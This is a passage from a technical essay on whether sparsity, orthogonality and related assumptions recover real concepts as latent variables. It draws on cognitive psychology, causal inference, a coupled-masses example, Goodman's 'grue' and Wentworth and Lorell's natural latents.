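Bengio and Anirudh Goyal later turned this into a claim about probability distributions in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). They proposed that the joint distribution of high-level concepts is a product of factors that each involve only a few concepts. The claim is substantive only because the factors are small, since any distribution can be written as a product of factors if one factor may involve every concept. The concepts can still depend strongly on each other.

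Their evidence comes mostly from language. Databases of facts usually relate two things at a time, such as a city and its country. When circumstances change, people can often explain the change in one sentence, and they sometimes coin a new word when existing words don't suffice. The proposal covers only knowledge that people can put into words, which excludes much of perception and skill. It also concerns links between concepts, not links from concepts to pixels, so it is more relevant to mechanism sparsity than to structural sparsity. Lachapelle and colleagues name the proposal as an early inspiration for their theorem.

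However, short sentences are weak evidence for a sparse graph. They may be short because speakers and listeners can handle only a few ideas at once. Many short sentences can also add up to a dense graph. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, and one sentence about each pair would link every concept to every other. Goyal and Bengio's example of bouncing balls that follow their own paths until they collide has a dense graph because any two balls can collide, as with the billiard balls discussed earlier. A limit on how many concepts people consider at once is more like these occasional interactions, or sparse activity, than a fixed graph with few links.

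Some evidence suggests that people can recognise sparse structure. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016) models how a domain is organised by learning a sparse graph of its items. For colours, the learned graph is a ring in which each colour has two neighbours. The paper also cites experiments by Kemp and colleagues, in which people saw social interactions one at a time and seemed able to identify the overall form of the network. But these graphs link individual colours or people, while the graphs in the identifiability theorems link latent variables. People might also recognise a sparse graph without having expected the graph to be sparse.

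### Do people expect few, strong causes?

Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, proposed a formula for what people expect before they see any data. Suppose a gene is sometimes active, and we want to know whether a certain protein activates it. Let b be the probability that background causes activate the gene, and c the probability that the protein does. If these causes act independently, the gene is active with probability b + c − bc when the protein is present. Lu and colleagues proposed that people initially weight each pair of strengths in proportion to

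e^(−5(b + 1 − c)) + e^(−5(1 − b + c)).

This "sparse and strong" prior depends only on the difference between b and c, the strengths of the two causes. It is highest when one cause always works and the other never does, and about 74 times lower whenever the two are equally strong. The prior therefore favours exactly one strong cause, whereas a penalty on links would favour having no causes at all.

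For example, if the gene is active in 12 of 16 DNA strands without the protein and in all 16 with it, the value of c that best fits the data is 1, because the protein seems to have activated every strand that would otherwise have been inactive. But the prior favours a strong background cause as the explanation for the activity, which lowers the estimate of c. The prior takes a different form for a protein that switches genes off, because the protein has no activity to prevent unless there is a strong background cause. Lu and colleagues therefore predicted that people would rate some preventive causes as stronger than equivalent generative ones.

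They tested this on 74 students, who saw pictures of DNA strands with and without exposure to various proteins. One group estimated how many of 100 inactive strands each protein would switch on, and the other estimated how many of 100 active strands it would switch off. On average, the students gave preventive proteins higher ratings. The sparse and strong prior predicted the pattern of differences between the groups fairly well, while a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, predicts no difference. But the uniform prior fitted the ratings slightly better overall, though both correlated with them at 0.98. The sparse and strong prior also predicted that people would rate some weak generative causes above equivalent preventive ones, but the experiment did not reliably find this.

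In two further experiments, people gave their expectations before seeing any data. In one, 81 volunteers read about a drug trial and estimated how many of 100 people already had a fictional condition called malosis. The average estimate was 22.4 when the drug might prevent malosis and 7.9 when it might cause it. A similar experiment about genes, with 115 students, gave averages of 44.1 and 25.2. These results agree with the prior, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that people may assume scientists look for ways to prevent something only if it is already fairly common. Neither experiment measured how many causes people expected.

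Lu and colleagues justify the prior by people's limited mental capacity and leave open whether most events really have few causes. If strong causes are easier to learn, people will mostly learn about strong causes, whatever the world is like, and this experience will reinforce their expectation that causes are strong. The prior also loses its influence as data accumulate. A learner who favours sparse causes for these reasons may find the assumption useful even if it doesn't describe the world accurately.

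In *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, Yeung and Griffiths (2015) measured people's expectations without assuming a formula. They used iterated learning, in which each answer determines the data for a later question. If a participant estimated that a protein would activate 70 of 100 inactive strands, the computer generated the next sample in that sequence with a strength of 0.7. If people's answers are random draws from their beliefs after seeing each sample, the answers eventually follow their prior, wherever the sequence started.

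In the first experiment, 432 people each completed four sequences of 12 rounds, with initial strengths of 0.3 or 0.7 for the background and the protein. By the third round, estimates of the protein's strength no longer depended on the initial values, and in the last round they averaged about 80 out of 100. People expected a strong protein whether or not the background was strong. They often expected both causes to be strong, which is very unlikely under the sparse and strong prior. They also favoured causes that always or never work.

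Yeung and Griffiths then collected 19,439 judgements of causal strength from another 432 people, using 405 combinations of data for generative causes and 405 for preventive ones. They compared the average judgements with the predictions of three priors:

| Prior | Correlation, generative | Correlation, preventive | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.88 | 0.87 | 16.7 |
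| Sparse and strong | 0.67 | 0.87 | 21.6 |
| Measured by iterated learning | 0.90 | 0.91 | 13.5 |

The sparse and strong prior did worst overall. It performed best with the constant 5 in its formula reduced to 0.5, which makes the prior almost uniform. The prior probably looked better in the earlier study because that study used a much narrower range of data.

People also expected a strong candidate cause in other settings. Yeung and Griffiths repeated the first experiment with 360 people and stories about machines that detect a material, allergy medicines, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who try to make molecules emit light. People expected the machines to be the most predictable and the psychics the least. None of the four measured priors had the two peaks that the sparse and strong prior predicts for generative causes.

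These results support the "strong" half of the proposal much better than the "sparse" half. However, estimates of the background's strength still depended on their initial values after 12 rounds, so the evidence on how people expect the two causes to combine is less reliable. Each question also involved only one candidate cause, which a researcher in the story had chosen to test. People may reasonably expect such a cause to work, but that is little evidence of how many causes they would expect if they had to search for them.

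A better test of sparsity gives people several candidate causes. *Causal competition based on generic priors* predicts that a moderately strong cause should seem weaker if an unrelated strong cause of the same effect is also present at times. Powell, Merrick and colleagues (2013) reported competition of this kind in *Generic priors yield competition between independently-occurring causes*. This shows that people give one cause less credit when there is a stronger one, but not that they expect most concepts to have few links.

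### Can people separate size from shade?

Simon and colleagues argue that orthogonal effects match people's idea of separate concepts better than statistical independence does. They point out that hair length and gender are different concepts even though they are correlated. This is a good argument against requiring independence, but it doesn't favour orthogonality over other alternatives. They treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful concept rather than a property to verify in each data set, and offer no human judgements to support it.

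The closest psychological evidence comes from research on perceptual dimensions by Wendell Garner, Roger Shepard and others. In Garner's best-known test, people sort objects by one dimension as quickly as they can. For instance, they might sort squares by shade when size stays constant, when size varies independently of shade, or when every dark square is also large. If people can ignore size, they should sort at about the same speed in all three cases. Psychologists call such dimensions separable. Dimensions are integral if people sort more slowly when the irrelevant dimension varies independently, and faster when the two vary together, than when the irrelevant dimension stays constant.

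Psychologists also ask people to group objects freely. With separable dimensions, people tend to group objects that match on one dimension, such as squares of the same size. With integral dimensions, they group objects by overall similarity.

Another test uses judgements of how different two objects seem. Suppose two squares differ by 3 units in size and 4 in shade. If people add the differences, they get 7, called the city-block distance because it is how far you would walk along a grid of streets. If they combine the differences using Pythagoras's theorem, they get the straight-line distance, 5. People's judgements usually fit city-block distance better for separable dimensions and straight-line distance better for integral ones.

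*The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* gives the size and shade of squares as a typical separable pair, and any two of hue, saturation and brightness as a typical integral pair. Pitch and loudness also seem to be integral. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* describes experiments that first scaled the sounds so that changing one dimension did not alter the perceived value of the other. People still sorted the sounds more slowly when the irrelevant dimension varied independently, and faster when the two varied together. They grouped sounds by overall similarity, and straight-line distance fitted their judgements better. The agreement between these tests matters because letting a second dimension vary independently usually doubles the number of different objects, which may by itself slow people down in the sorting test.

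The distance test is closely related to the rotation problem in identifiability. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the differences of 3 and 4 become 4.95 and 0.71. The straight-line distance is still 5, but the city-block distance falls from 7 to 5.66. We can therefore tell which axes people use if their judgements follow city-block distance, but not if they follow straight-line distance, because then every rotation fits equally well, as it does for data from Gaussian latents.

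This is a problem for the idea that orthogonality defines separate concepts. IMA needs a distance that defines angles, such as straight-line distance, and city-block distance doesn't define them. If we measured the distance between observations by people's judgements, IMA would apply most naturally to integral dimensions, where those judgements favour no particular axes.

In a simplified colour space, brightness is height, hue is the angle around a central grey axis, and saturation is the distance from that axis. We could replace hue and saturation, which are polar coordinates, with a red–green coordinate and a yellow–blue one. The coordinate directions are perpendicular in both systems, so both have an IMA contrast of zero, as in the Gaussian counterexample. Orthogonality alone doesn't explain why people have words for hue and saturation, or why they find the two hard to separate.

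For squares that vary in size and shade, orthogonality agrees with human perception. On a fine grid of pixels, a small change in size affects only the edge of a square, while a change in shade affects its whole area, so the two directions of change are almost perpendicular. Structural sparsity fails for these squares, as it does for the triangle drawings discussed earlier, so it could not separate size from shade, though people do so easily.

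Integral dimensions suggest that a concept can correspond to a group of latents. A learner might recover colour as a three-dimensional block, separate from shape and position, and leave the axes within the block undetermined. Several of the theorems described earlier guarantee only this kind of recovery. Integral dimensions are harder for people to separate, but people can still learn to talk about hue and brightness separately. Many colour words don't name a dimension. "Brown" refers roughly to dark shades of orange, so it describes a region of colour space that depends on all three dimensions.

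### Concepts with many correlated features

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that everyday categories such as birds or furniture often lack a single defining feature. Their members have overlapping sets of features, and people consider a member more typical if it shares more features with the others, as a robin does compared with a penguin. Rosch also stressed that features occur in clusters. For example, animals with feathers usually have wings and beaks. The philosopher Richard Boyd later proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that underlying mechanisms, such as shared ancestry, tend to keep together.

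A concept of this kind affects many observations, but this doesn't violate structural sparsity, which restricts how the sets of observations affected by different concepts overlap, not their size. Clusters can help a learner, because methods based on anchor features look for correlated observations. Among living animals, feathers are close to an anchor feature for birds, but wings are not, because bats and many insects also have them.

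The harder problem is that features in a cluster can influence one another or share other causes. Large dogs tend to live shorter lives than small ones, so size and lifespan remain dependent even among dogs. A single latent for "dog" cannot explain this, so a model would need another latent, such as size. A learner that assumed a dog's features were independent would make the same kind of mistake as a model that ignores the effect of breathing on a chest X-ray.

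Most of the identifiability theorems also assume that latents vary smoothly. Some birds are more typical than others, but an unusual bird such as a penguin is still fully a bird. It may therefore be better to treat a category as a region or cluster of latent values than as a latent itself. In the mixtures of Gaussians discussed earlier, "dog" could correspond to a component of the mixture, while size and colour would be latents that vary within it. Proving that a model recovers the latents wouldn't then show that it recovers the category, because the mixture might group animals differently from how people do.

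### Concepts that affect almost everything

Some concepts influence nearly everything we observe about a person or a society. Wealth affects where people live, what they wear and what they eat. Under structural sparsity, the narrower concepts are usually the harder ones to recover. Taste in clothes affects only what someone wears, and wealth affects everything that taste does, so a learner that counts links could mix wealth into its latent for taste. The rotation-based method DSReg can avoid this, but only under its stronger assumptions about the latents' distribution.

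Mechanism sparsity accommodates broad influences better. Suppose each price depends on its own past and on inflation, but no single price noticeably affects inflation or the other prices. Inflation has many links, but the graph still satisfies the graphical criterion because every latent affects its own future and no influence between two latents runs both ways. Goyal and Bengio's proposal also allows concepts with many links, since it limits the number of concepts in each factor, not the number of factors that involve the same concept.

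Moral and legal concepts raise a different difficulty, because other latents may fully determine them. For example, whether a conviction is just depends on facts such as whether the defendant is guilty and whether the trial was fair. If these facts settle the matter, justice can't vary while they stay the same, so a model with an invertible mixing function can't include it as an additional latent. We could replace one of the other latents with justice, but justice and the remaining latents would then have to determine the one we removed. People can use a concept like this to summarise a situation without treating it as a separate source of variation.

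### Dogs and animals

Narrower and broader categories cause a similar problem. A dog that is not an animal is impossible, so the concepts "dog" and "animal" fail the full-support condition, which requires every combination of the latents' values to be possible.

Simon and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which two variables always have the same value, and accept that a learner can't tell them apart without further supervision. They suggest that experiments or deliberate data collection can supply combinations missing from natural data. This works for altitude and temperature, but no experiment can produce a dog that isn't an animal, because being an animal is part of what "dog" means.

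We could try to avoid the problem by changing coordinates. Suppose a measures how animal-like something is and d measures how dog-like it is, both between 0 and 1. Since d can't exceed a, the possible values form a triangle. If we replace d with the ratio t = d/a, then a and t can take any combination of values between 0 and 1 as long as a is positive. But t means "dog-like for an animal", and it is undefined when a is zero, much as grey has no hue.

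The new coordinates are also not orthogonal. If we observe a and d directly, so that x₁ = a and x₂ = d, the original directions are perpendicular. In the new coordinates, x₂ = at, so the columns of the Jacobian are (1, t) for a and (0, a) for t. Their inner product is at = d, which is positive if the object is even slightly dog-like.

If one of the new coordinates depended only on a, any coordinate perpendicular to it would have to depend only on d, and some combinations of values would again be impossible. A pair of coordinates that satisfied both of Simon and colleagues' conditions would therefore have to mix "dog" and "animal" in both coordinates. In this example, the conditions meant to define concepts exclude the two concepts that people actually use.

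Other theories make weaker assumptions about which values the latents can take. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study data from several known conditions, such as different experiments or environments. Their common-support assumption requires the concepts to have the same possible values in every condition, relative to a reference distribution fixed in advance. This distribution can assign zero probability to dogs that aren't animals, so the assumption allows nested concepts. But if one set of photographs contained only dogs and another also contained cats and chairs, they would violate the assumption. Recovering the concepts also requires further assumptions that rule out mixtures of them.

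Anchor features offer another way to separate nested concepts. Suppose we have yes-or-no facts about many objects. Whether something eats depends on whether it is an animal, and once we know that it is, learning that it is a dog doesn't help us predict whether it eats. Whether it barks depends, roughly, on whether it is a dog. Each concept then has its own anchor feature, an observation that depends directly on that concept alone, even though being a dog implies being an animal.

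Correlation between the concepts need not be an obstacle either. The 2021 theorem about anchor features requires each latent's variance to exceed its covariance with any other. If 40 per cent of the objects are animals and 10 per cent are dogs, the variances are 0.24 for "animal" and 0.09 for "dog", and the covariance is 0.06. Any such pair meets the requirement as long as some animals are not dogs and some objects are not animals. The theorem's limit on correlation therefore allows a hierarchy, though yes-or-no concepts may not meet its other conditions.

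## Do these assumptions find real structure or a convenient description?

Suppose two equal masses sit in a thick liquid. A spring joins each mass to the wall on its side, and a third spring joins the masses to each other. Let z₁ and z₂ be their displacements to the right of their resting positions. In each time step, a wall spring removes a tenth of its mass's displacement, and the joining spring moves each mass towards the other by a tenth of the difference between the displacements. With random jolts added, the next values are

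z₁′ = 0.8z₁ + 0.1z₂ + noise,
z₂′ = 0.1z₁ + 0.8z₂ + noise.

The jolts are independent Gaussians of equal variance. The temporal graph has four links, because each mass affects itself and the other.

Now let p = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and q = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the rescaled sum and difference. Their next values are p′ = 0.9p + noise and q′ = 0.7q + noise. The new noise terms are also independent with equal variance, so this graph has only two links. If a camera films the masses, a decoder that starts from p and q can produce exactly the same video as one that starts from z₁ and z₂, so more footage cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Every other rotation of the latents needs four links. The sparsest model is therefore unique, and a sparsity penalty selects the sum and difference even when the goal is to recover the individual masses.

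### Why the theorem does not settle the case

If the masses are the true latents, this system violates two assumptions of Lachapelle and colleagues' 2021 theorem. As in the earlier linear example, the dynamics don't meet the variability condition. The masses also have the same parents and children, so the graphical criterion fails.

The sum and difference satisfy the graphical criterion but also fail the variability condition, so the theorem supports neither description. A researcher could notice this because the learned dynamics would also be linear.

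In other cases the problem can't be detected from the data. If a model with Gaussian latents of fixed, equal variance meets all the theorem's conditions, rotating its latents so that they mix and gain links produces another model that fits the data equally well. The rotated model has more links, but its matrices of derivatives still span only as many dimensions as the original graph has links, so it violates the variability condition. If the rotated latents were the true ones, the data would be the same and a sparsity penalty would return the original latents instead. This resembles Locatello and colleagues' argument about independent latents. The theorem shows that at most one model of the data can meet all its conditions, up to relabelling and rescaling, but not that the process behind the data meets them.

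### What each description is good for

Someone forecasting the system should probably use the sum and difference. After ten steps, an initial displacement in the sum shrinks on average to 35 per cent of its original size, and one in the difference shrinks to 3 per cent, so a long-range forecast can almost ignore the difference.

Someone who plans to hold the left mass still should use the masses. The right mass then keeps its old rule, with z₁ set to a constant, while the sum and difference both lose theirs. Other changes to the system favour one description or the other:

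| Change | Equations altered for the masses | Equations altered for the sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the left mass still | left mass | both |
| Double the strength of the left wall spring | left mass | both |
| Double the strength of the joining spring | both | difference |
| Replace the joining spring with a rigid rod | both | difference |
| Push both masses equally | both | sum |

For example, doubling the stiffness of the joining spring changes all four coefficients for the masses, but if we track their sum and difference instead, it only reduces the difference's coefficient from 0.7 to 0.5. Doubling the stiffness of the left wall spring only reduces one coefficient for the left mass from 0.8 to 0.7, but it makes the sum and difference affect each other.

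Recording actions doesn't always favour the masses. If the data include a push on the left mass, the masses need five links in total and the sum and difference need four. Adding a separate push on the right mass brings both descriptions to six. The objective used by Lachapelle and colleagues has separate penalty weights for temporal links and action links, so when the totals tie, the latents the method returns would depend on which weight is larger.

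*A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* argues that scientists should justify their variables by the limits of their measurements, data and modelling techniques. On this view, there need not be a further question about which description of the masses is right. Identifiability research usually assumes that one description is right, because it defines success as recovering the true latents.

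### Sparsity and the choice of language

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that simplicity depends on language. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

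The first hypothesis seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose "bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date when defining "green", which would mean grue if examined before that date and bleen otherwise.

The two descriptions of the masses are symmetrical in a similar way, since we can define either pair of variables from the other. They are harder to tell apart than green and grue because they agree about everything we could observe, whereas examining emeralds after the date would separate Goodman's hypotheses.

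Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considered pairs of motionless particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent across the population of pairs. He then redescribed each pair using C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. Each variable affects only its own future in both cases, so counting links doesn't distinguish the two descriptions.

C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. If we assume that causally unconnected variables should be independent, we could therefore prefer the positions. But Spirtes points out that when the variables are Gaussian and the system is linear, infinitely many redescriptions satisfy this assumption, which is the same rotation problem as in linear ICA.

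In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extended Spirtes's result to general linear causal models and examined whether interventions or a preference for simpler systems could help select the variables. In his models, each case receives its noise once and then settles into equilibrium. He left open whether the same results hold when new noise arrives at every step, as it does for the coupled masses.

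Sparsity methods answer part of Goodman's objection. They search over all the latents that fit the data instead of counting links in a language chosen beforehand, so researchers who start from the masses and those who start from the sum and difference will both find a minimum of two links.

However, we still have to decide what to count. If two sensors each record the position of one mass, structural sparsity favours the individual positions as latent variables, while mechanism sparsity favours their sum and difference. Whether a unique minimum exists depends only on the counting rule and the set of models. It is evidence about the world only if we also assume that real systems tend to have few links of the kind we are counting.

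### Are some variables more natural than others?

The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some languages match the structure of the world better than others. In his view, a few perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, account for the objective similarities between things. Other properties can be defined in terms of these, and the longer the definition, the less natural the property, so green is more natural than grue. On this view, simplicity is a guide to the truth only if we measure it in a language whose basic terms refer to natural properties.

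This is a reasonable answer to Goodman, but it doesn't help much with the masses. The position of a single mass seems natural, but so does the centre of mass, which is half the sum of the two positions, and physicists use both. The comparison is even harder for inflation or extraversion, because nobody can define them in terms of fundamental physics.

Lewis's view may be correct, but it doesn't imply that the sparsest latents of a particular system are natural. If sparse laws were a sign of natural variables, the sum and difference of the masses' positions would be more natural than the positions themselves. But if we doubled the stiffness of the left wall spring, the combinations that evolve separately would become 0.53z₁ + 0.85z₂ and 0.85z₁ − 0.53z₂, and it would be strange if replacing a spring changed which properties were natural.

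### Mechanisms that can be changed separately

Another reply, based on causation, is that the real variables might be those whose mechanisms we can change one at a time. *Graph-Based Models for Causal Inference* defines this property, modularity, as the condition that interventions alter only the mechanisms they directly target. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended modularity in 1999 as a central part of causal explanation. If each equation in a model represents a separate mechanism, we should in principle be able to disrupt one equation and leave the others intact.

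Nancy Cartwright objected that many causal systems are not modular. One of her examples is a carburettor, which mixes fuel and air for an engine. Several of the equations describing it depend on the shape of the same chamber, so altering the chamber to change one equation changes others too. She concluded that the equations can be causally correct even if nobody can change them separately.

Hausman and Woodward replied that modularity doesn't require every practical change to be local. Reshaping the chamber affects several variables at once, so it doesn't count as an intervention on any one of them, but another intervention might change only one. They argued that if separate interventions are impossible even in principle, the equations don't represent distinct mechanisms.

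This answer is plausible, but it makes modularity partly a standard for good causal models rather than a discovery about all causal systems. A researcher who assumes modularity to recover latent variables needs the stronger claim that the system has parts like those the model describes, and that each can be changed without changing the others.

The masses are modular whether we describe them by their individual positions or by the sum and difference of those positions. We can hold one mass and leave the other free. We can also fix the difference with a rigid rod and leave the sum free, or fix the sum with a gear that makes the masses move equally in opposite directions and leave the difference free. The joining spring resembles Cartwright's chamber only in the first description.

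Spirtes considered whether location could break this kind of tie. Suppose P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, so C = 7 and D = 8. Setting P₁ to 0 changes both C and D. Likewise, reducing C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving both particles, the first from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4. The second action seems less local because it requires coordinated changes in two places at once.

But Spirtes gave two reasons not to rely on this. First, a prediction about an intervention applies even if the intervention happens by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could bring it about reliably. Second, many variables don't have separate locations. For example, inflation and gross domestic product describe the same economy, and two personality traits can belong to the same person.

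Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, makes the related objection that Woodward's theory of causal explanation lacks effective constraints on which variables to use. Modularity can rule out some sets of variables, but more than one set may remain.

### Which actions count as interventions?

Even if separate interventions are the right test, researchers can apply it in a circular way. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, analyse a natural rule for deciding whether an action is an intervention on a given set of variables. The action must give those variables the intended behaviour, leave every other variable's dependence on its direct causes unchanged, and create no new dependencies. They prove that any action meeting these conditions produces the distribution the model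 predicts. An action with a different result therefore doesn't count as that intervention, so no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive observations.

They illustrate this with cholesterol. Suppose LDL and HDL cholesterol are independent standard Gaussians, and a heart disease score has mean 2 × LDL − HDL. A researcher who measures only total cholesterol will find that each extra unit predicts a half-unit increase in the score. If a drug raises average LDL by 1, total cholesterol also rises by 1, but the average score rises by 2 instead of the predicted 0.5.

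Under the circular rule, the researcher can keep the model by saying that the drug also acted directly on heart disease. Only drugs that preserve the old relation would then count as interventions on total cholesterol alone. For example, a drug that raised LDL and HDL by half a unit each would count, and it would raise heart disease by exactly 0.5.

*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes how cases like this have led researchers to restrict which variables they accept as causes. The same ambiguity arises outside biology. Spirtes describes two independent binary variables, which we can picture as coins, and a third variable that records whether they differ. If the coins match, turning over either one makes them differ. A researcher who knows only the third variable has no reason to treat one action rather than the other as the proper intervention on it.

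Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a rule can't avoid the circularity if it meets four conditions that seem reasonable. One is that an action counts as a modelled intervention if it has exactly the same effect. Relaxing the conditions makes refutation possible. For example, if we required every action to change only one latent, the LDL drug would refute the model based on total cholesterol.

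But this rule is very strict. Pushing one of two coupled masses would refute the description by sum and difference, and pushing both would refute the description by masses. A milder version counts only the simplest action that achieves a given change. For example, a study of whether smoking harms the heart would exclude people who take up vigorous exercise at the same time as cigarettes. However, this version requires a measure of how simple an action is, so Goodman's problem arises again for actions.

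### Orthogonality as a definition

Simon and colleagues avoid some of these questions by including orthogonality in their definition of a concept. They also call orthogonality a design criterion for the representation a researcher wants, which is easier to defend. A researcher can choose to look for latents with perpendicular effects, just as one can look for principal axes, without claiming that nature or other people use them.

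The definition doesn't make their theorem trivial, because orthogonality alone doesn't exclude solutions such as the wavy grid on the table. But the latents that the theorem identifies are concepts by definition. Perpendicular latents would count as concepts even if no person recognised them, and familiar ideas that failed the criterion would not.

Their claim that orthogonality matches people's intuitions is empirical, however, and the definition can't make it true. If people consistently separated two properties whose effects were far from perpendicular, or consistently failed to recognise properties whose effects were perpendicular, that would be evidence against the claim. The psychological findings discussed earlier are mixed.

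They also argue that the idea of a factor loses its meaning if several sets of latents explain the data equally well. But a unique set of latents isn't always meaningful. The coupled masses have a unique sparsest description, yet the individual masses still matter to anyone who wants to hold one of them.

Finding perpendicular latents is not always evidence of real structure. Simon and colleagues point out that if latents are allowed to depend on each other, the observations themselves can serve as latents. The mixing function is then the identity, whose columns are perpendicular, and this model can fit any distribution.

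Photographs allow a stronger test because the possible images form a curved surface in a space with many more dimensions. An orthogonal model requires every pair of latent directions to be perpendicular on that surface. Two latents form one pair and three form three, and a smooth surface with two or three dimensions always has perpendicular coordinates over a small enough region. Four latents form six pairs, and a typical curved surface with four or more dimensions has no such coordinates, even over a small region. We could therefore learn something substantial about the images from a good orthogonal model with many latents, but only relative to a chosen way of measuring distance between them.

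Full support is easier to test. In an example from Simon and colleagues, one binary latent affects another, but the two differ in 10 per cent of cases, so every combination occurs. In 100 cases with the first latent at zero, the chance of never seeing the second at one is about 0.00003. A combination that is missing from a large sample is therefore either very rare or impossible.

Simon and colleagues treat full support as a property of the process that generates the data, not of any finite data set. They can always attribute a missing combination to insufficient data, so the claim is testable only if they say in advance how much data, or which experiment, should reveal that combination.

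For the coupled masses, the latents that their criterion selects depend on how the motion is limited. Suppose we observe the two positions directly, and stops on the track limit how far each mass can move. The two positions have perpendicular effects on the observations, and so do their sum and difference. But the positions can take every combination of values within their limits, while the sum and difference can't both be large, so the criterion selects the positions. If the stops instead limited the sum and difference separately, it would select those.

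Simon and colleagues suggest recovering the factors first and working out their causal relations afterwards. This can save effort when the causal relations are unclear, but the choice of factors determines whether there is any interaction to find. For example, the masses influence each other, while the sum and difference do not.

### Tests that separate the two readings

Latents that capture real structure should remain useful for purposes that played no part in selecting them. If they are only a convenient description, the best choice of latents should change with the purpose. Researchers can test this, though the result will apply only to the range of purposes they try.

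Separate interventions are the most direct test, as long as researchers decide beforehand which actions count and what each should change. They might fit a model to video of the robot, the tree and the ball, then move each object by hand. If each learned latent responded to only one object, that would be strong evidence that the latents correspond to separately movable things. The actions should include some that favour rival descriptions, because someone who tested the coupled masses only by pushing both equally would find support for the sum and difference.

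We can test whether latents transfer to new settings by running the same method separately on data from two settings and comparing the latents it returns. For the coupled masses, doubling the stiffness of the joining spring doesn't change the sparsest latents, but doubling the stiffness of the left wall spring does. In the second case, a sparsity penalty would return different combinations of the same two masses, which suggests that it found a convenient description of each setting.

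We can also keep the latents fixed and see how much of the model we have to re-estimate after a change. Changing the left wall spring means re-estimating less if the latents describe the individual masses, while changing the joining spring means re-estimating less if they describe the sum and difference. A fair test therefore needs several kinds of change, preferably ones that the researchers didn't use to choose the method.

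Agreement between methods with different inductive biases is better evidence than agreement between training runs of one method, because different methods are less likely to make the same mistake. Sparsity, orthogonality and the shape of the noise could each provide a check. For example, suppose the coupled masses receive occasional sharp kicks instead of Gaussian jolts, and each kick hits only one mass. The sum and difference would then jump at the same moments, so their noise would be dependent and the individual masses would be better candidates for the latent variables. If the kicks came from someone shaking the whole apparatus, or from a fault in the joining spring, the sum and difference would be better candidates.

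In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso use independent components to detect poorly defined variables before they lead to mistaken causal conclusions. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that the structure they find is real, because methods that use the same camera or network architecture may share errors.

Human judgements can test whether latents match human concepts. Researchers could show people pairs of images that differ in one learned latent and ask whether one thing or several changed. They should include pairs from rotated versions of the same latents as a control, and must not use the answers to choose the penalty or the number of latents. If people reported a single change more often for the learned latents than for the rotated ones, the method would have found something that matters to people. But people may share the method's bias towards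 simple descriptions. Most people would probably describe the coupled masses as two objects, while a physicist might prefer the sum and difference, and neither preference would show that the other description was false.

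## Can a latent variable be unique without an assumption about how the data arose?

The structural methods try to recover the latents of a true generating process. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead consider two people who make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different latents. They ask when one person can be sure that their own latent is a function of the other's, without knowing what the other's latent is. The answer depends on the distribution of the observations and how we divide them into parts, and requires no mixing function or true generating process.

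### Two conditions

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and treat the first 1,000 flips and the last 1,000 as two observed parts, X₁ and X₂. A natural latent must satisfy two conditions:

1. Mediation: given the latent, the parts are independent. The coin's bias satisfies this, because once we know the bias, the first batch tells us nothing more about the second.
2. Redundancy: we can still read off the latent after removing any one part. Whether most flips are heads nearly satisfies this, because the two batches almost always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

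With more than two parts, redundancy has a weak version, in which all the parts but one are enough to recover the latent variable, and a strong version, in which any single part is enough. The 2025 paper uses the strong version. A thousand rolls of a biased die approximately satisfy the weak version, since 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as 1,000, but they don't satisfy the strong version because a single roll reveals very little. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest grouping the rolls into two halves, which also gives better error bounds.

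Either condition is easy to meet alone. The first batch is a mediator because, once we know its value, it is fixed and can't vary with the second batch. A constant is perfectly redundant. It is harder to find one informative latent that meets both conditions.

### Why a natural latent is unique

Let Λ be any mediator, and let Λ′ be any latent that each part determines by itself.

1. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
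2. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same quantity, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

If both latents are natural, the argument works in both directions, so each is a function of the other. It also works for the weak version of redundancy. Given Λ, the parts vary independently, so we can reach every possible combination by changing one part at a time. None of these changes can alter Λ′, because the remaining parts determine it, so Λ′ is the same for every combination.

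Real latents usually meet the conditions only approximately. The mediation error ε₁ is the information, in bits, that the two parts still carry about each other once we know Λ. The redundancy error ε₂ is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after we see only one part, using whichever part leaves more. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂.

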